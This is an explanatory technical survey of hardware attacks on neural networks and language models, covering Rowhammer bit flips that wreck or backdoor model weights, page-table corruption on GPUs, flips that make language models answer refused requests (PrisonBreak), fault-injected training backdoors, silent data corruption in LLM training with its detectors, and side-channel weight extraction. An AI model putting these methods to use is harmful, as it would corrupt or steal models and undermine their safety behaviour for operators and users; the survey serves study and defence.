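Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells at regular intervals, usually 64 milliseconds in DDR4 (common in computers) and 32 milliseconds in GDDR6 (common in graphics cards).

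To read anything in a row, the chip opens the whole row and copies it into a buffer. Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows electrically, and their cells lose a little charge. A few disturbances between refreshes do no harm. But if a program makes the chip open the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby may lose so much charge that the chip reads the opposite value. The refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength. The attacking program accesses only its own memory, but the flipped bit can belong to another program.

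Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of row openings needed to flip a bit at about 139,000 in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Small variations in manufacturing leave weak cells in different places even on chips of the same model, so an attacker has to test each chip to find them.

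### What one flip does to a weight

The most harmful flip in a floating-point weight is in the top exponent bit. An FP16 weight of 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, has an exponent field of −6 + 15 = 9, which is 01001 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11001, or 25, so the weight becomes 2²⁵⁻¹⁵ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The flip multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and every weight is 2⁻⁶. The unit's sum is about 15.6. After the flip, one input contributes 1,024, so the other 999 have little effect on the sum. The next layer then receives a value far outside the range of its inputs during training.

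Nearly all trained weights are between −2 and 2, and in FP16 every weight in this range has a top exponent bit of 0. Therefore, only a flip from 0 to 1 does this kind of damage.

In INT8, flipping the top bit turns 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101). This is a large error for one weight, but −123 is still within the possible range of INT8 weights.

### Wrecking a model or planting a backdoor

An attacker who only wants to ruin a model has many bits to choose from. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a 2019 simulation in which flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight lowered accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable to such an attack.

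A backdoor is much harder to plant because the flips have to change the answers on triggered inputs without changing others. These attacks are white-box because the attacker uses a copy of the weights to find suitable bits. The attacker also adjusts the trigger pattern so that the altered weights respond strongly to it.

The number of bit flips researchers report needing for a backdoor has fallen quickly. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier attacks on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

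| Attack | Flips needed | Weight format | Assumption about the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (2020) | 84 | INT8 | Any bit can flip |
| ProFlip (2021) | 12 | INT8 | Any bit can flip |
| Don't Knock (2023) | At most one per memory page | INT8 | Each chosen bit can flip |
| OneFlip (2025) | 1 | FP32 | The one chosen bit can flip |

The drop from 84 to 12 flips comes from choosing bits better, since both attacks use the same number format and make the same assumption about the memory. The drop from 12 to 1 probably comes partly from an easier format, since OneFlip attacks FP32 weights, where one flip can change a weight by many orders of magnitude.

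### What a real memory chip allows

Roy and colleagues argue that these counts understate how hard the attacks are on real hardware. An operating system handles memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. To flip a particular bit of a model, an attacker needs a page with a weak cell in exactly that position, and the cell has to flip in the right direction. The attacker must then get the system to store the part of the model containing that bit on that page.

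A rough calculation shows that two chosen bits on the same memory page are much harder to flip than one. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 33 weak cells per million, measured on 40 DDR4 modules. One gigabyte has 262,144 pages, so if weak cells are spread evenly, about 8.7 pages (262,144 × 0.000033) have one in any given position. Some of these cells flip in the wrong direction, but the attacker can probably find a page for one chosen bit. For two chosen bits on the same page, the expected number of suitable pages is about 0.0003 (262,144 × 0.000033²), so the search will almost certainly fail. An INT8 version of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, fills only 66 pages, so if the attacker needs to flip 84 chosen bits, some of them must share a page.

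The second difficulty is that hammering also flips other bits. It disturbs every weak cell in the neighbouring rows, including cells that hold weights the attacker wanted to leave alone. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. On the module with the fewest weak cells, it worked well against ResNet-20. On the other two, the attack success rate was 83% and 67%, and clean accuracy fell from 90% to 78% and 64%. On the larger VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules. An operator would notice losses of this size. However, Roy and colleagues ran OneFlip with the hammering settings of their own attack, and gentler hammering might have caused fewer unwanted flips.

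Their own method first records which bits flip on each page of the target's memory, then looks for an arrangement of the model in which all of these flips together produce the backdoor. The attack success rate was about 90% on every module. For the INT8 networks, the attack took 70 to 86 flips on ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 on VGG-16, far more than the 12 that ProFlip needs in theory. Clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 85% on ResNet-20 and from 94% to 91% on VGG-16.

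Much of this success rate is due to the trigger, a 10-by-10-pixel patch that covered about a tenth of the image and had a pattern fitted to the network. With this patch alone, the undamaged ResNet-20 classified 62% of images as the attacker's class in INT8 and 49% in FP32. The bit flips raised these rates to 95% and 90% on one module, increases of 33 and 41 percentage points.

A defender can use the same record of weak cells to keep the model off the affected pages. When Roy and colleagues did this, accuracy returned to 91% and the attack success rate fell to the level of the trigger alone. The share of pages to avoid ranged from 7.1% to 60.9%, depending on the module. Reloading the model from an intact file also removes the flips, since they exist only in memory.

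### The first flips on a graphics card

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer attacks only on the main memory of computers and phones, including memory that a phone's processor shares with its built-in graphics unit. Most large models run on separate graphics cards (GPUs) with their own memory. Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits on such a card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but none on two other cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

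They then attacked five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with weights in FP16. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. The attacker didn't need to know the weights. In each of 50 attempts, they stored the model at a slightly different place in memory, so that the weak cell held part of a different weight. They reported the worst result for each model.

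Two of the four flips tested hit the top exponent bit, and either one was enough to destroy all five classifiers. Average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1%, which is what random guessing achieves with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 started with the highest accuracy, 80%, and fell below 0.1%. These figures are for the most damaging of 50 attempts, but the average loss already exceeded 99% of the original accuracy after eight. The other two flips hit the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

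The bit flips did not seriously damage FP32 models. Their weights take up four bytes instead of two, and none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit. This was due to chance and to how little memory the team had tested, and Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find a suitable cell.

### Replacing a block of weights through the memory map

A flip can also change which numbers the model reads, without changing any stored weight. Programs find their data through a page table, which lists the physical location, or frame, of each page of their memory. Suppose the table lists a page of weights as being in frame 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the leftmost bit flips, the entry becomes 1101, or 13, and the program reads whatever is in frame 13. A 4-kilobyte page holds 4,096 INT8 weights, so one flip can replace all of them.

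Deep-TROJ, which Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this kind of fault to insert a backdoor. The attacker searches for a block of weights to replace, a replacement block, and a trigger that works with the replacement. This is similar to subnet replacement, except that the attacker can't write the new values freely and has to use a block that a flipped page table entry can point to. Since the original weights remain intact in their old location, error correction on those memory cells has nothing to repair. A check that reads the weights through the same page table as the model would still read the replacement block.

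Several attacks in 2026 corrupted page tables on real graphics cards, with a different aim. The attacker changes an entry in its own page table so that it can write to the table itself. It can then map any part of the card's memory into its own program and read or overwrite that memory. The position of weak cells no longer limits the attack on the model, because the attacker needs only one suitable flip and could then write a complete subnet or swap every weight.

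Hu and colleagues took this route and gained access to all memory on the card and in the host computer, in 63 seconds on average. They also tested many more cards than anyone had before, all with ECC off. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 when the team ran the 2025 method on them. Sims's news report, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, lists Ada cards as affected, but the team's tests do not support this. Sims also reports that the team later found the RTX 3060 to be vulnerable, and that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

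In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such access on an RTX A6000 with ECC off to alter one instruction in a mathematical library that a model used. The model's accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were still correct, so an operator who compared them with a trusted copy would have found nothing wrong. The team also copied a language model's weights from the card. They then took full control of the host computer, even with its IOMMU on, which restricts the parts of the computer's memory that a card can reach. Hu and colleagues' attack on the host worked only with the IOMMU off.

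### Flips in language models

Quantisation gives language models some protection against bit flips, because a flip moves an INT8 weight by a limited amount, but Abumandour and colleagues found that this protection doesn't cover every parameter. Quantisation usually leaves a few small groups of parameters, such as the normalisation weights, in a more precise format. These parameters are a tiny share of the model, so a random flip rarely hits them, but one that does can change the values of many units at once.

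The team tested four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models answered 56% to 63% of the questions correctly before the attack.

- In simulations that let the attacker place flips freely, at least 81.5% of runs brought each model down to chance accuracy. The successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips.
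- On a real computer, with weak cells in fixed places, median accuracy also fell to 25% for all four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-4-Mini.

Unlike most earlier attacks, this one is grey-box. It also doesn't need a weak cell in one exact position, because any flip within the sensitive parameters will work. On a simulated module with only 0.01 weak bits per million, the chance of being able to flip one particular bit was 0.26%, while the chance of being able to flip some suitable bit was at least 94.8% in the six convolutional networks also tested. But the attack can only make the model useless for everyone, which an operator would soon notice.

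Subverting a model still requires precise flips. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) used at most 25 chosen flips to make language models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Abumandour and colleagues classify this attack as requiring the weights and exact bit positions. The attack uses no trigger, so sending the running model a few harmful test requests should reveal it.

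### Refresh-based protection

Memory manufacturers have tried to stop Rowhammer with target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours before they lose too much charge. Most DDR4 modules include TRR, and Lin and colleagues found signs of a similar defence in the GDDR6 memory of the A6000.

TRR stops simple attacks that hammer one or two rows, but the chip can track only a few rows at a time and doesn't check continuously. Attackers can open many other rows as decoys so that the chip misses the ones being hammered. All the successful attacks on graphics cards got past TRR in roughly this way, as did Roy and colleagues' tests on DDR4 and Abumandour and colleagues' attack on language models.

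Two newer methods close some of these gaps. Refresh management (RFM) counts how often a bank's rows open and gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when activity is high. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) keeps a counter for every row, so decoys can't push a dangerous row off the list. Both methods slow the memory, which has to pause normal work for the additional refreshes, and PRAC also needs space for its counters. Hu and colleagues point out that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards already include RFM, but that studies of processors with DDR5 found none that used it. Some newer graphics memory may use it, which would be one explanation for the lack of flips on the Ada cards.

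### Error-correcting code

ECC accepts that bits may flip and tries to repair them. The memory stores extra check bits with the data, chosen so that only some combinations are valid. The simplest code of this strength stores every bit four times, so the valid words are 0000 and 1111:

- One flip turns 0000 into 0001. The nearest valid word is 0000, so the memory restores it.
- Two flips give 0011, which is equally close to both valid words. The memory detects the error but can't repair it.
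- Three flips give 0111. The nearest valid word is now 1111, so the memory "corrects" the remaining bit and returns the wrong value without a warning.

Real memory uses a more efficient error-correcting code with similar limits. NVIDIA does not publish the code it uses, but the behaviour of the A6000 suggests that each byte of check bits covers 16 bytes of data. So an attacker needs two flips within the same 16 bytes to cause an error that ECC can't repair, and usually three to cause an error that it doesn't report.

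ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory capacity on cards with GDDR6. In Lin and colleagues' 2025 measurements on the A6000, it also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. ECC is off by default on these cards, and the GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented them out that way.

NVIDIA has advised turning ECC on, both in a July 2025 security notice on Rowhammer and when Hu and colleagues reported their attack. This was reasonable at the time, since flips were too rare for two to occur close together. The GPUBreach team lists its attack as not working with ECC on. But attackers had already defeated ECC on computers' main memory, first in DDR3 and later in DDR4 and DDR5, so there was little reason to expect it to protect graphics cards permanently.

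In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) broke this protection by producing far more flips. They tested four workstation cards from the same generation as the A6000. The table compares their results with those of the earlier attacks, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because the teams searched different parts of memory.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Tested with ECC on |
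|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One RTX A6000 | 16 | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | No |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 | 1,032 on average | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Yes, on the A6000 only |

With ECC on, the GPUThor team caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to a wrong value. When the card detects an error it can't repair, every program on it stops and the card must be reset. These errors occurred about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service 23% of the time.

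They also took control of the host computer with ECC on. The silent error allowed this even with IOMMU protection enabled. Some of the detected errors also allowed it, but only with that protection off. Detected errors could be used because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected an error, and programs could use the corrupted data during that time. The preparation took four days and the final step took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about one minute on each of the four cards.

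Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, notes that NVIDIA had by then recommended ECC for a year. ECC is an incomplete defense, but it helps a lot. Hammering four banks of the A6000 produced about 57,000 flips with ECC off, but only 95 uncorrected errors with it on. All but one of these caused a crash, which is bad for the operator but makes it hard to corrupt a model unnoticed. An administrator can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, which rises sharply during an attack, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

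The GPUThor team gained control of the host, which would let an attacker overwrite any weights on the machine. The team did not corrupt a model, so this danger to parameters is an inference. It suggests stronger error-correcting codes, which would take up more memory, or hardware mechanisms that prevent the flips, such as refresh management (RFM) and per-row activation counting (PRAC).

The results so far concern workstation cards, while the largest models usually run on data-centre cards, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Neither the 2025 tests on the A100 nor the GPUThor team's tests on cards with HBM produced any flips. These tests don't rule out flips in HBM, because researchers who tested HBM2 chips with special laboratory equipment did find Rowhammer flips, and newer versions of HBM have error correction inside the chip that can hide single flips from a test. Strangers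 would also find it harder to share these cards in a way that allows the attack, because NVIDIA's methods for dividing a card between customers can give each one separate memory banks.

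## Hardware faults while a model is being trained

During training, a processor's arithmetic mistake carries over into the model's weights. A wrong value in the forward pass changes the later activations and the loss, and through them the gradients. The optimiser then writes the error into the weights and into its own running averages. The next checkpoint saves both, so resuming from it doesn't remove the error. If the processor makes a mistake while a finished model answers a question, that answer may be wrong, but the next one starts from the same weights as before. A bit flip in the stored weights lasts longer, though reloading an intact file removes it.

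Later training may correct the error, or it may continue from the altered weights and follow a different path. When training runs on many machines, the error also reaches every other copy of the model.

### One wrong gradient in an optimiser with momentum

Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight w. The momentum m averages recent gradients g, and v averages their squares. With common settings, each step computes

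m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
w ← w − η · m/√v

where η is the learning rate. These formulas leave out weight decay and two small corrections. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps of about the same size as weights with large ones.

Suppose the gradient of one weight has been 0.01 for a long time and η is 0.001. Both m and √v are then 0.01, and every step lowers the weight by 0.001. In one step, a fault makes the hardware return a gradient of −1 instead of 0.01. All later gradients are correct.

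| Step | Gradient | m | √v | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.00100 |
| Faulty step | −1 | −0.091 | 0.033 | +0.00274 |
| 1 step later | 0.01 | −0.081 | 0.033 | +0.00244 |
| 10 steps later | 0.01 | −0.025 | 0.033 | +0.00076 |
| 50 steps later | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.032 | −0.00029 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.022 | −0.00046 |

The single wrong gradient makes the weight move in the wrong direction for 22 steps. The weight rises by about 0.021 in that time, whereas it would have fallen by 0.022 without the fault. The momentum then recovers, but v takes much longer, so even after 1,000 steps the weight changes at less than half its normal speed. In a real run, the gradient would also change as the weight moved, and would often push it back.

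Most developers limit such damage with gradient clipping, often with a bound of 1. This works like the norm clipping of federated updates. If the hardware returned minus ten billion as the gradient for a single weight, clipping would reduce it to −1. But clipping would also divide all the correct gradients by ten billion, so the model would learn almost nothing from that step.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that if the gradient norm becomes infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by a factor of zero, and the optimiser moves the weights by their old momentum alone. In a run on thousands of machines, one infinite gradient could waste every machine's work for that step, though the team tested only a single graphics card. Without clipping, v can become infinite and the affected weights then stop changing,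 which stalled training completely in one test.

### Deliberate faults that leave a backdoor

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker could use faults during training to give a model a behaviour that needs no further faults. They believed theirs was the first attack of this kind. The attacker doesn't change the training images or their labels, but watches which image the machine is processing and disturbs the computation at chosen moments.

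Suppose an attacker wants the trained network to classify pictures of other things as an 8. During training, the attacker causes a fault whenever the machine processes certain images of an 8, about half of them in total. The fault sets the outputs of some ReLU units in one hidden layer to zero. These images are still labelled 8, so the later layers learn to treat zeros in these units as a sign of an 8. The network learns to recognise normal eights from the other half.

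After training, the attacker looks for an image x that produces the zeros without a fault. Each disturbed unit has to satisfy

w·x + b ≤ 0,

where w and b are its weights and bias. This requires the weights of those units, and Breier and colleagues assume that the attacker can read them through a side channel. Many images usually satisfy the inequalities, so the attacker can also ask for one that resembles a particular picture. The team used simple icons, which came out looking like icons with some noise. There is no fixed trigger that a defender could search for or block.

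They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) with two small networks and simulated the faults in software. The attack success rate, here the share of these constructed images that the network assigned to the attacker's class, ranged from 60% to 100%.

- The fully connected network had 128 units in the attacked layer. Across 100 attacked versions, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without the attack.
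- In the convolutional network, disturbing 20% of the units worked for 8 of 12 constructed images, and disturbing 40% worked for all 12. With 60% or more, no image satisfied all the inequalities. Accuracy was between 95% and 97%.

The success rates are rough because they rest on only 12 images per attacked network. It is also unclear how practical the attack is. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so disturbing 25 units on half of them takes about 75,000 precisely timed faults per pass through the data, unless one fault can silence several units at once. Breier and colleagues note that equipment costing less than $100 can make a chip skip an instruction, but this requires physical access. They expect an attacker to need a remote method for the servers where most training takes place.

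Further training without faults would remove the attacker's advantage, because the weights would change and the constructed images would no longer silence the right units. Unlike a backdoor made of inserted weights that get no gradient from clean data, this one is not protected against further training.

Breier and colleagues suggest that developers construct such images themselves and retrain the network if it assigns many of them to one class with high confidence. High confidence is required because clean networks also assign between a third and all of the images to a single class. However, most of the confidence values reported for clean networks are below 10%. With ten classes, the most likely class always has a probability of at least 10%, so these values must measure something else or contain an error.

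Some attacks target models that a developer adapts from an existing one. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, uses temporary memory faults in the weights to create a lasting backdoor. In a related attack by Cai and co-authors, the attacker uses Rowhammer to flip selected bits of a clean public model, and fine-tuning then produces a backdoored one. *DeepBaR* (2024) uses faults in the computation instead and reports a higher attack success rate than DeepVenom. The model's accuracy fell by at most 0.8% on average, and the paper proposes retraining on the attacker's images as a countermeasure. Nobody seems to have published a backdoor planted in a large language model by faults during training.

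### Silent data corruption on production machines

Much more is known about accidental faults in language model training. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without an error signal. Manufacturing defects, ageing, heat and radiation can all cause it. Error-correcting code gives little protection because it checks stored data, and these errors usually arise during computation. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated such an event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption.

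Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they returned wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. The software performed every operation in a fixed order, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference came from the faulty hardware.

They first compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, and copied the healthy machine's values over the faulty ones after each comparison so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers were wrong in the forward pass. On 13 of the 15 machines, less than 0.002% were wrong. The errors tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values differed from the correct ones by more than a hundred times the correct value. In a second test, they reset the weights after every step and compared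 the gradients. The error was never larger than 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up while training a model with the architecture of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps on each machine. The loss curves were almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights moved steadily further from the correct ones. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. They conclude that an error mainly pushes the model onto a different path, and that ordinary training then widens the gap.

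Hardware errors during training can therefore change a model's weights a great deal without visibly affecting the loss, so a normal loss curve doesn't prove that the hardware computed correctly. But these errors were random, and the results don't show that an attacker could change a model in a chosen way. Many sets of weights have about the same loss, and a random change can easily lead to another harmless set. A backdoor requires a particular change in behaviour, and FooBaR achieved one only with simulated control over which units failed on which images.

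The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on six question-answering tasks, and the results also suggest that the drift is mostly harmless. On the mathematics task, reordering the training examples on a healthy machine changed 57% of the model's answers, while faulty hardware changed at most 42%. Accuracy was usually similar on faulty and healthy machines. The exception was a machine where the loss jumped near the end of one task, and accuracy was 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. Similar jumps on other machines did little harm because they came earlier and training had time to recover.

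These were short runs on single machines. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is, and that NaN values appeared in larger models.

Ma and colleagues first tried to detect the errors with checksums. If C = AB is a matrix product, the sum of each row of C can be computed by adding up the columns of B and multiplying A by the result. This takes much less work than repeating the multiplication, and the two answers should agree apart from rounding. The method raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 machines. The team instead recommends recomputation, in which an extra copy of the model repeats one regular copy's work at each step and compares the gradients. They didn't measure the overhead, but in a run with 100 copies it would take about 1%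 more hardware. If the extra copy checked the regular copies in turn, it would check each one once every 100 steps.

### Recomputing suspicious steps

Altenbernd and colleagues recompute a step only when something looks wrong. They trained LLaMA-based models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. To simulate a fault, they flipped a bit in an input to a matrix multiplication and restored it afterwards, so that only the result was wrong.

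Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. In the forward pass they mostly caused brief disturbances, but in the backward pass they could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to 10¹⁹ or to infinity. As on Ma and colleagues' machines, the weights always ended up different from those of the fault-free run, even when the loss was normal.

Frequent faults did much more damage than rare ones. In the smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand.

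Their detector measures how far each step moves the weights. For each group of parameters, it takes the root mean square of the changes, and R is the largest of these values. The alarm goes off if R jumps by more than

μ / (α√ΔG),

where μ is the average jump early in training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α is a sensitivity setting of 0.05. If the norm rises by 1, R has to jump by more than 20 times the usual amount, but if it rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. An infinite or NaN gradient norm also sets off the alarm. The program then repeats the step from the same weights and data before it updates the model.

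The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted for one to five steps.

| Model | No faults | Faults | Faults with recomputation | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Without recomputation, the models finished with about the same loss that a fault-free model had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each fault therefore set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Going back to an old checkpoint, the usual remedy, can lose many more steps.

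The recovery looks perfect partly because the team switched the faults off during recomputation, whereas a defective chip might make the same mistake again. The faults were also far more frequent than in real training, and the team placed them in the two operations in the backward pass where faults did the most harm.

### Faults that fade and faults that last

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared faults in different parts of a transformer. In attention, each position in the text has a query, a key and a value. The model compares queries with keys to set how much each position draws on the values of the others. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two language models, one with 124 million parameters and the other with 135 million. They recorded the largest change in the loss and the change remaining at the end.

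| Where the fault occurred | Immediate effect on the loss | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Small | Among the largest |
| Values and feed-forward outputs | Large | Mostly faded |
| Normalisation outputs | Large | Also lasting |
| Gradients in the backward pass | Similar for most parts | Large for most parts |

Faults in queries and keys are hard to notice because the model converts their comparison into weights between 0 and 1, which hides extreme values. The model still draws on the wrong positions, and the gradients from that step reflect the mistake. An operator who watches only for jumps in the loss would therefore tend to notice faults whose effects fade and miss some whose effects last. The runs were only about 800 to 950 steps long, so a lasting effect means one that was still present when the run ended.

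In the backward pass, the size of the gradients mattered more than where the fault occurred. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the number larger. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ in bfloat16 has an exponent field of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies it by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, the field becomes 122, or 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536, which does little harm. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which scales all the gradients by the same factor, and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. This doesn't help if the fault flips the highest exponent bit, which is 0 with or without scaling.

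The system computes all queries and keys twice in the forward pass and compares short fingerprints of the results. Elsewhere, it checks whether a layer's values grow much more on one machine than on the others. If either check fails, it repeats the whole step.

They tested this by training models with the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B on six graphics cards, with 813 faults, about one per step. When each fault produced 100,000 wrong numbers, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended with a loss 0.0006 above that of the fault-free run. The checks made training 1.65% slower for Llama and 6.76% slower for Qwen, not counting the time spent repeating steps.

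The checks caught every fault in the queries and keys. Across the whole forward pass, they caught 43% of faults for Llama and 41% for Qwen when each fault produced ten wrong numbers, and 86% and 78% when each produced 100,000. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

Xia and colleagues also tested Altenbernd and colleagues' detector on the same faults, and it left a larger error in the final loss than their own system did. It slowed training by 11% to 12%, compared with 1% or less in the original tests, but these figures aren't directly comparable because Xia and colleagues used several cards instead of one.

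### Finding the faulty machine, and the limits against an attacker

Repeating a step saves the run, but the operator still has to find the defective chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that chips at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, often passed general stress tests and then failed on particular training data. The company's diagnosis system therefore replays the exact computation and data that triggered the failure, and has handled 40 incidents in production. Lei, Zheng and colleagues found existing methods too slow or too inaccurate, so in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) they developed a two-stage detector that works during training. Their paper draws on 35 million GPU hours.

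The designers of these systems had accidental faults in mind. An attacker who can cause a fault at will might repeat it during the recomputation, so that both results agree. Recomputing on a different machine makes this harder. Methods that act only after an alarm can also miss a deliberate fault, because it doesn't have to produce a large update. FooBaR's faults set some outputs to zero, which probably wouldn't make the gradients jump enough to trigger Altenbernd and colleagues' detector.

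Ma and colleagues' additional copy works without an alarm. Like random spot checks in a pipeline, it would probably miss a single fault but catch an attack that needs many faults. If it repeated the work of one randomly chosen copy out of 100 at each step, on separate hardware that gives exactly the same results, an attacker who had to disturb one copy at each of 1,000 steps would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping every check.

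## Side channels that leak a model

Backdoor attacks such as FooBaR assume that the attacker can read a model's weights through a side channel. Researchers have extracted weights through side channels since 2018, but almost always from very small networks or from the first layers of larger ones.

### Why a computation leaks

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch draws a little current, so the chip's power draw depends on the numbers it is handling. Researchers usually predict the power draw from one of two counts. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in its binary form, and the Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ. If a chip overwrites 0110 with 0111, the new value has a Hamming weight of 3, but the Hamming distance is 1. The Hamming weight tends to fit when a chip sends a value over its internal wiring, and the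 Hamming distance when it overwrites a stored value, as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues explain in *BarraCUDA* (2023).

Changing currents also create an electromagnetic field. An attacker can pick it up with a probe held over the chip, and can position the probe to measure mainly the part that does the relevant computation.

A model's running time can leak information about it because some operations take longer than others. *BlackJack* (2023), a paper on protecting small devices, cites measurements showing that common activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the ReLU, had clearly different running times. Some programs also save time by skipping multiplications by zero. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes an attack that used the time saved to predict which class the model had chosen.

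Shared caches leak in a similar way. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor, and programs on the same machine often share one. If the victim's program has just used a routine from a shared library, another program can load that routine faster than usual. By timing these loads, an attacker can work out which routines the model calls, and from these the order and size of its layers. When several customers take turns using a graphics card, the delays as it switches between them leak similar information.

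An attacker usually has to be near the device to measure its power draw or emissions, though the survey also lists remote power measurements on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) that cloud customers share. To exploit caches and delays, an attacker can run a program on the same cloud machine. Encrypting the model in memory only partly protects it, because the pattern of memory accesses can still reveal the architecture, and the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply with them.

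### Guessing one weight at a time

Correlation analysis is the standard way to turn such measurements into weights. Cryptographers developed it to extract secret keys. The attacker knows the inputs and wants to find a weight w:

1. The attacker runs the device on many different inputs and records the power draw or emission each time. Each recording is called a trace.
2. For every possible value of w, the attacker calculates its product with each input and predicts the leakage, for example as the Hamming weight of the product.
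3. The attacker calculates how well each candidate's predictions correlate with the measurements.
4. The candidate with the highest correlation is the best guess.

The correlation is

r = Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄) / √(Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)² × Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)²),

where h<sub>i</sub> is the prediction for input i, t<sub>i</sub> is the measurement at the moment of the multiplication, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. It is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 if there is no relationship. The formula removes averages and scales, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power the rest of the chip draws or how much one bit adds.

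Suppose w is 3, 5 or 9, the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the measurements are 22, 39, 31 and 28 in arbitrary units.

| Candidate | Products | Hamming weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.98 |
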